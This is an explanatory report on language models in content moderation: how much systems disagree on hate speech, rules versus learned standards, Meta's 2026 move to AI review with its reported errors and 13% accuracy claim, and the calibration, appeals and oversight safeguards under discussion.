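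On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2. Scores varied most for groups defined by education, interests (such as animal rights activists) and class, and least for those defined by sexual orientation, gender and race. Scores for "woke people" ranged from 0.42 with OpenAI's service to 0.94 with Mistral's, and scores for Christians ranged from 0.59 to 0.97.

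These gaps don't necessarily lead to different decisions, because the scores measure different things. Perspective estimates toxicity, the moderation services report confidence, and the language models rated severity from 1 to 10. OpenAI's service appears to flag a sentence at 0.40 and Mistral's at 0.63, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence that each scored 0.5.

Decisions are easier to compare. If two systems give different yes-or-no answers on a share *d* of the sentences, at least one of them is wrong each time under any single rule. Their error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ therefore satisfy

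*e*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ *d*

If two systems disagree on 20% of posts, at least one has an error rate of 10% or more. The disagreement rate doesn't show which one, and it sets no upper limit on error, because two systems can agree and both be wrong. For example, the high agreement on slurs against Black people doesn't prove that the systems handle such slurs correctly. For positive sentences such as "All [slur] are great people", Claude still gave scores of 0.86 or more, while OpenAI's service gave 0.14 or less.

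Without a rule, there is often no correct answer to compare a model's rating with. Many policies don't protect people for being "woke" or for their level of education, so systems can reasonably differ on whether insults about these traits are hate speech. The prompt asked the language models to rate the text "for hate speech" without defining the term. The study therefore measured the models' default standards, not their ability to follow a policy.

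A smaller check suggests that those defaults are hard to change. Fasching and Lelkes tested 1,000 sentences with ten prompts, which varied the definition of hate speech, among other things. Each model gave nearly the same answers across prompts (Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement). Prompt wording mattered far more for older VLMs on memes, but these sentences were much blunter. The definitions may also have been too similar to change many verdicts. Bluesky's detailed rules and exceptions had a much larger effect.

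### Written rules and learned judgment

Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Rules*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than a missing definition. Legal theory distinguishes rules, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, from standards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. A rule settles most questions in advance, while a standard leaves them to whoever applies it. Facebook's hate speech policy has become much more like a set of rules, growing from about 50 words in 2011 to 1,600 in late 2024, before Meta cut it to about 1,300. Over the same period, Facebook shifted enforcement to models that weigh context in ways nobody can fully trace.

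Keydar and colleagues call the result "rules by the millions". They argue that a language model has learned a vast number of small, rule-like patterns, and that it combines them in a way that resembles human discretion but involves no reasoning about values. Users can read only the published policy, not the patterns that determine what happens to their posts. Regulators and Meta's Oversight Board, an appeals body that the company created, also mostly examine the policy.

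As an illustration, the researchers gave Google's Gemini a one-sentence definition of hate speech and an antisemitic claim about Jewish ownership of American television. Gemini labeled the claim hate speech when it appeared alone and when the text attributed it to Steve Bannon, a right-wing American political strategist, but not when the text attributed it to the *New York Times*. The definition didn't mention sources, so Gemini must have applied a standard that wasn't in it. The example covers only one model, and a fairer test of the argument would use a policy that states how to treat quotations.

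The Bluesky results count against the strongest version of the argument, because detailed rules did change what the models flagged. But the rules still left some discretion in how to apply them. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 usually chose the same label under the full policy, but they sometimes relied on different parts of it. For example, Gemma labelled one crude insult to Christians as intolerance, while Qwen labelled it as rudeness. Two of the researchers reviewed such disagreements and agreed only slightly better than chance on which model had decided better (Cohen's kappa of 0.27). Human moderators would presumably have disagreed about many of the same posts, so not all of this discretion comes from using a model.

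In RuleSafe-VL, most verdicts stayed the same when the purpose or audience changed, even though the policy made that change decisive. This suggests a different problem from the one Keydar and colleagues describe, because models that enforced policies like flexible standards should change their verdicts easily with the circumstances. InternVL behaved much like an old keyword filter, prohibiting whatever looked dangerous. Models can thus be too sensitive to a fact that the policy doesn't mention, such as who made a claim, and not sensitive enough to one that it does mention.

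Keydar and colleagues recommend regular independent audits of moderation models, with the results made public. An auditor could test for both failures with pairs of posts that differ in one fact, which matters under the policy in some pairs but not in others. The model's verdict should change only when the fact matters. The auditor wouldn't need to see the model's weights or trust its stated reasoning.

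## Meta's move to AI moderation in 2026

In 2026, Meta began using large language models to decide many of the cases that human reviewers used to handle on Facebook and Instagram. The company says the models make fewer mistakes than people. Users, political campaigns and some of its own employees have complained of wrongful removals and restrictions, though not all of these errors involved language models.

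### From second opinions to half of all reviews

In January 2025, Meta announced that language models would give a second opinion on some posts (Bernard, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, 2025). That May, the US public radio station WYSU (2025) quoted a quarterly report in which Meta wrote that the models were beginning to exceed human performance in "select policy areas".

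In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI enforcement systems "over the next few years", once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. The systems use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta also planned to rely less on outside companies for human reviewers.

Meta reported that in early tests, one system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. None of the results concerned hate speech, satire or memes. Meta also wrote that the systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, and can adapt to changing slang, code words and emoji, but it published no scores for these abilities. In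 Kim and colleagues' test of new Korean words, models defined few of the latest words unaided and many more after a web search, so how well Meta's systems handle new slang may depend heavily on how Meta keeps them up to date.

The change was faster than "the next few years" suggests. By June, language models had replaced people for about half of review requests, and Meta aimed for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to *Financial Times* figures repeated in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the halfway point to 2025. Meta also cut about 8,000 jobs that spring, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). APC's *Meta’s AI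 ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* notes that the cuts included staff on the teams that deal with harmful content.

### Account bans reported in July

In July, the *New York Times* described several people whose accounts Meta had wrongly banned. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells some of the cases. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

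Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesman, replied that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. If so, these bans are not evidence about the new models. In one case, Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost several accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. If the hackers posted such material, a model could have classified it correctly and the ban would still have affected the wrong person.

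The cases are more informative about appeals. Constantin says Hanson's appeal was rejected automatically. Portugal is in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act bars platforms from deciding such complaints by automated means alone, so a fully automated rejection would seem to break the law. In its March announcement, Meta had said people would keep "a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts.

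### Errors during the autumn elections

In October, the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the country's electoral court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. According to Wallace, the campaign alleged that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also cited automatic translations that turned "Flávio futuro presidiário!!", meaning "future prisoner", into "future president". "Future president" is presumably much more common in training text, so the translation model may have chosen it over the correct wording, much as a language model can choose the older meaning of a slang term. Such an error wouldn't explain the alleged limits on sharing.

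Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were more restricted than Bolsonaro's. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that differences in the errors between candidates undermined Meta's explanation. But a technical fault can affect candidates unequally, for instance if it depends on particular words or on how often an account posts. To tell a fault from bias, the court would need to know what triggered each restriction.

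On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta first attributed this to an unusually high rate of activity such as posting and sharing. The next day, however, its spokesman Andy Stone said that a tool using Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags through the account at about four times the earlier rate, and that Meta's security systems had mistaken this for bot traffic (quoted in Hutchinson, *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI*, 2026). If Stone's explanation is right, the system misjudged the account's behaviour rather than the content of its posts, so a better understanding of memes or slang would not have prevented the suspension.

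Meta also blamed its systems for restrictions on a US Senate candidate in Florida. These three cases were serious because they happened during election campaigns, but they are weak evidence about language models.

### Employees' complaints and Meta's reply

The most direct criticism of the new models comes from employees' November interviews with the *Guardian*, which Dupré (2026) summarizes in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The employees said the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts they should leave up. Users also find it harder to get these mistakes corrected. Some teams had shrunk to half or two thirds of their former size, and one employee who tried to contact teams about a problem found that they no longer existed.

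Unlike outside researchers, these people have seen the systems at work. But they may have reasons to oppose the job cuts, and their accounts contain no error rates. Published tests give only mixed support for the complaint about language. In Wang, Ren and colleagues' study of six languages, the better general models did about as well on Arabic memes as on English ones, though this is weak evidence about the hundreds of languages that people use on Facebook.

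Meta rejected the criticism, telling the *Guardian* that the same rules apply to everyone on its platforms and that claims of political bias in enforcement are "baseless". It said that in its latest tests the new systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations. Users can also appeal. It is plausible that the systems are more accurate than human reviewers, since people reviewing posts quickly make many mistakes. Even if Meta is right, wrongful removals would continue, because a 13% reduction leaves 87% of the mistakes.

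Meta had already given the same two figures to the *Financial Times* in June and to the *New York Times* in July. Either later tests produced the same results, or Meta was still citing the earlier ones in November.

### What 13% fewer mistakes could mean

The word "mistakes" could mean several things. Suppose human reviewers judge 10,000 posts, 2,000 of which break the rules. The reviewers find 1,600 of these and wrongly remove 400 harmless posts. The table shows what Meta's figures would mean for the same posts under three definitions of "mistakes". All the counts are invented.

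| | Violations found | Violations missed | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1,600 | 400 | 400 |
| AI, if 13% fewer harmless posts are removed | 1,760 | 240 | 348 |
| AI, if the share of removals that are wrong falls by 13% | 1,760 | 240 | 371 |
| AI, if misses and wrongful removals together fall by 13% | 1,760 | 240 | 456 |

Under the last definition, wrongful removals would rise by 14%, because finding more violations reduces the total number of errors by more than 13%. Meta's wording and its reference in March to "over-enforcement mistakes" suggest one of the first two definitions, but Meta has not published one.

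The average can also hide large differences between languages. If 90% of the human reviewers' mistakes were on English posts, a system that made 20% fewer mistakes in English and 50% more in other languages would still make 13% fewer overall (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87). So Meta's figure and the employees' complaint could both be true.

The same goes for types of content. In March, Meta reported that mistakes on sexual solicitation had fallen by more than 60%. If such posts accounted for a fifth of the human mistakes in the later tests, and mistakes on them fell by 60%, mistakes on all other content would have fallen by only about 1%. This is only an illustration, since the tests may have covered different content, but it shows why an average is weak evidence of performance on hate speech or satire.

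An outsider assessing the claim would first need to know how Meta chose the posts. A random sample of all posts on the platform would contain mostly harmless ones, while a sample of posts already sent for review would contain mostly violations. The posts should also be recent, because a test on posts from the spring could not measure how the models handled jokes about the autumn elections.

Meta would have to separate the results by language and type of content, with enough posts in each group. If human reviewers are wrong about 10% of posts, a 13% reduction would lower that error rate to 8.7%. Detecting this difference reliably with separate samples requires about 7,900 human decisions and 7,900 AI decisions. Meta can easily collect that many in English, but it would need as many in every other language.

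The comparison also depends on who decided which verdicts were mistakes. If Meta used its own specialists, they may have applied unpublished instructions, and if they could see the AI's verdict, it may have influenced them. Annotators often disagree about hateful posts, so some apparent mistakes would be differences of judgment. It also matters which people the AI was compared with, since a contractor with a few seconds per post is easier to outperform than an expert with several minutes.

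A system with a lower error rate can still make more errors if it makes more decisions. With 13% fewer mistakes per decision, total mistakes rise once the number of decisions grows by more than 15%. Meta presents extra capacity as one of the new systems' advantages.

### Unknown training and unknown causes

Meta has not disclosed whether its moderation models are zero-shot or fine-tuned. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Meta had used Google's Gemini and that the training included human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* also says "People train the AI." At least some of the systems are therefore probably not purely zero-shot, although "train" could mean fine-tuning or, loosely, writing instructions and choosing examples for a prompt. Employees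 have since been told to switch to Muse Spark, Meta's own model, and it is not public whether Meta trained it on the same decisions.

Knowing whether Meta's model is zero-shot or fine-tuned on appeals would help to predict its errors. A zero-shot model may apply a definition of hate speech that differs from Meta's policy. A model fine-tuned on appeals should follow Meta's conventions more closely, but appeals are not a random sample of posts, and the model may still do badly on new formats and words. In earlier tests, the fine-tuned detectors often lost most of their advantage when the memes changed.

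The public also doesn't know whether domain shift, some other fault or a staffing cut caused any given error. Each should show up differently in Meta's records. Domain shift would make initial moderation decisions worse on recent slang, new formats or rarer languages than on familiar posts. A software fault would more likely start suddenly, perhaps after an update, and affect familiar posts too. If Meta had only cut too many staff, initial decisions would be as accurate as before, but corrections would take longer. The employees describe both wrong removals and slow corrections, so there may be more than one cause. Meta's records may not be good enough to identify the causes, since heise online reports internal criticism that the company lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta denies.

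### How one wrong verdict becomes many

A wrong score does the most damage when it falls just above the threshold for automatic removal, because no reviewer sees the post before the system removes it. Raising the threshold sends more posts to reviewers, which is hardest for a platform with fewer reviewers to handle.

When a meme is widely copied, a model can repeat the same mistake on every copy. Suppose a harmless meme appears in 10,000 posts. If different reviewers judged the copies independently, each with a 10% chance of error, they would wrongly remove about 1,000. A model that gives every copy the same verdict will remove either none or all 10,000. Both could average a 10% error rate over many memes, so a figure like Meta's doesn't show the difference. Real reviewers' errors are not fully independent, because the same meme can confuse many people. A model's repeated error is also easier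 to undo, since one correction can restore all the copies.

Hash matching, an older technology, has the same weakness. A program turns a known image into a short code and looks for the same code in new posts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, includes the method in its history of automated moderation. Platforms have used it mainly against terrorist content and images of child sexual abuse. If a harmless image is added to the list of known images by mistake, the program will reliably find copies of that image too.

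Appeals can correct these errors, but only if the second judgment is reasonably independent of the first. Suppose users appeal 400 wrongful removals. A reviewer who judges each post afresh and is right 90% of the time restores 360. A model that repeats the first model's decision 90% of the time restores only 40. The platform would then record 40 reversals instead of 360, and the first model would look much more accurate than it is.

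According to the Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression*, platforms' safety teams already use language models to help manage appeals and draft notices to users. This could be harmless if a person still decides the appeals. But if models decide them and Meta continues to train on the decisions, wrong verdicts upheld on appeal will become training data, and the next model will learn to repeat them.

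### Calibration and the posts that need a person

Platforms try to limit such errors by sending uncertain cases to people. This works best if the model is well calibrated. If *s* is the model's estimate of the probability that a post breaks a rule, perfect calibration means that, for every value *p*,

P(post breaks the rule | *s* = *p*) = *p*

Of all the posts that get a score of 0.9, for example, 90% should break the rule. A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort *N* posts into groups by score and compare each group's average score with its actual share of violations:

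error = Σ (*n* / *N*) · |actual share of violations − average score|

Here *n* is the number of posts in the group. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero.

Suppose a platform automatically removes every post that scores 0.95 or higher. If the model is calibrated, at most 50,000 of every million removals are wrong. If only 80% of the removed posts break the rule, 200,000 are wrong, and no reviewer sees any of them before removal. A model can also lose its calibration when it moves from a benchmark to a platform, because hateful posts may be much rarer there. A score of 0.95 that is accurate on a benchmark where half the posts are hateful would correspond to a probability of only about 5% at the prevalence that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter, even if the hateful and harmless posts each looked the same as those in the benchmark.

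Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful for choosing which cases to review. If 0.3% of posts are hateful, a model that gives every post a score of 0.003 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish hateful posts from the rest. A more practical measure is the number of errors among the least confident verdicts. If a model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and reviewers check the 100 verdicts with the lowest confidence, they will find about 10 mistakes if confidence is unrelated to accuracy. If they find 60, confidence is a valuable guide to which verdicts need review. Meta could publish this number for each language without revealing how its models work.

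ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025) warns that language models can give wrong answers confidently and that they misread irony, satire and reclaimed slurs. It describes the risk of confident errors in general terms and doesn't measure calibration.

Lu and colleagues' 2026 test addressed the question more directly. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 recognized few of the posts that needed more information, so a platform that relied on them to choose posts for human review would have sent reviewers few of those posts. But the models answered only yes or no, and numerical scores from them might have worked better.

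A platform could instead check whether a verdict changes when the post is slightly altered. Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment, which hid parts of memes, gives a rough idea of how well this would work. Sending the unstable "hateful" verdicts to reviewers would have caught more than a third of the false positives, but reviewers would also have had to recheck about a sixth of the correct flags. Instability barely helped find missed hate, because correct "harmless" verdicts changed almost as often as wrong ones. A platform could also send reviewers the posts on which two models disagree, but this would miss the errors that both make.

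Coded language is a problem for all these methods. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), a public comment from a nonprofit that monitors online antisemitism, describes an Instagram video in which Hitler dances in front of Auschwitz. The text on it reads "6 million" followed by a juice box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds similar. A model would probably flag the video based on the images alone. If someone posted only the text as a comment, a model that hadn't learned the code would interpret it as a number and a drink, and nothing in the text would lower its confidence.

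Meta also plans to leave the most nuanced and high-stakes decisions to people. Appeals against disabled accounts are easy to identify, but a nuanced post has to be recognized as nuanced before it can be sent to a reviewer. If a model does this sorting, it can miss the same irony or code word that would make it misjudge the post. Reviewers therefore also need to check a random sample of the system's confident verdicts, including posts it left up.

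### Safeguards from the EFF and the Oversight Board

The EFF published a two-part analysis of automated moderation in July 2026. In the first part, it accepts that automation can spare people from viewing disturbing material and might eventually reduce mistakes. In the second, it recommends that automated systems help human moderators rather than replace them, for instance by choosing posts for review. It also says that users should be able to explain the context of a removed post, and that a person should decide the appeal promptly. The EFF wants companies to disclose when and how they use automation and to audit it regularly for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data.

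The EFF also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for fair moderation under which companies should automate removals only with "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of those processes". That confidence has to come from evidence about how well the whole process works, not from a model's own confidence score. The principle sets no minimum accuracy, so a company could claim to meet it based on unpublished tests.

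Human review is most useful where a wrong removal is especially harmful. Meta says technology is better suited to areas such as illicit drug sales, where sellers keep changing their tactics. But in the EFF article *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information*, Pinsof and York (2026) report that automated systems can mistake health education for drug sales. They want people to play a greater role when a system flags sensitive health information or political expression.

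Review also has to be fast. The measures Meta listed for the Brazilian court included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. That is much faster than the week Hanson waited, but it could still come too late, since the No Kings suspension lasted only 90 minutes and covered the busiest part of the day. For such accounts, a person would have to check before the system acts, unless there is an urgent danger.

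Meta's Oversight Board has broadly favoured the change. In March, its co-chairs wrote that better models could reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in neglected languages (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish its results from testing and red-teaming, in which people try to make a system fail. In June, the Board called for a fair appeals process in its first ruling on permanent account bans, according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026).

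On October 1, the Oversight Board opened a wider inquiry, described in its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It asked the public how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, how platforms should route difficult cases to people, and how to test and audit the systems. It also asked about appeals, languages with little training data, and posts with images, audio or video. The resulting report will offer guidance to all companies that use language models for moderation.

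The Board has had early access to Meta's new system, so it may be able to examine evidence that outside researchers can't. But the access is confidential, and the Board has not said how much of what it learned it can publish. If the report includes error rates by language and explains who judged the errors, outsiders could begin to check Meta's 13% figure.
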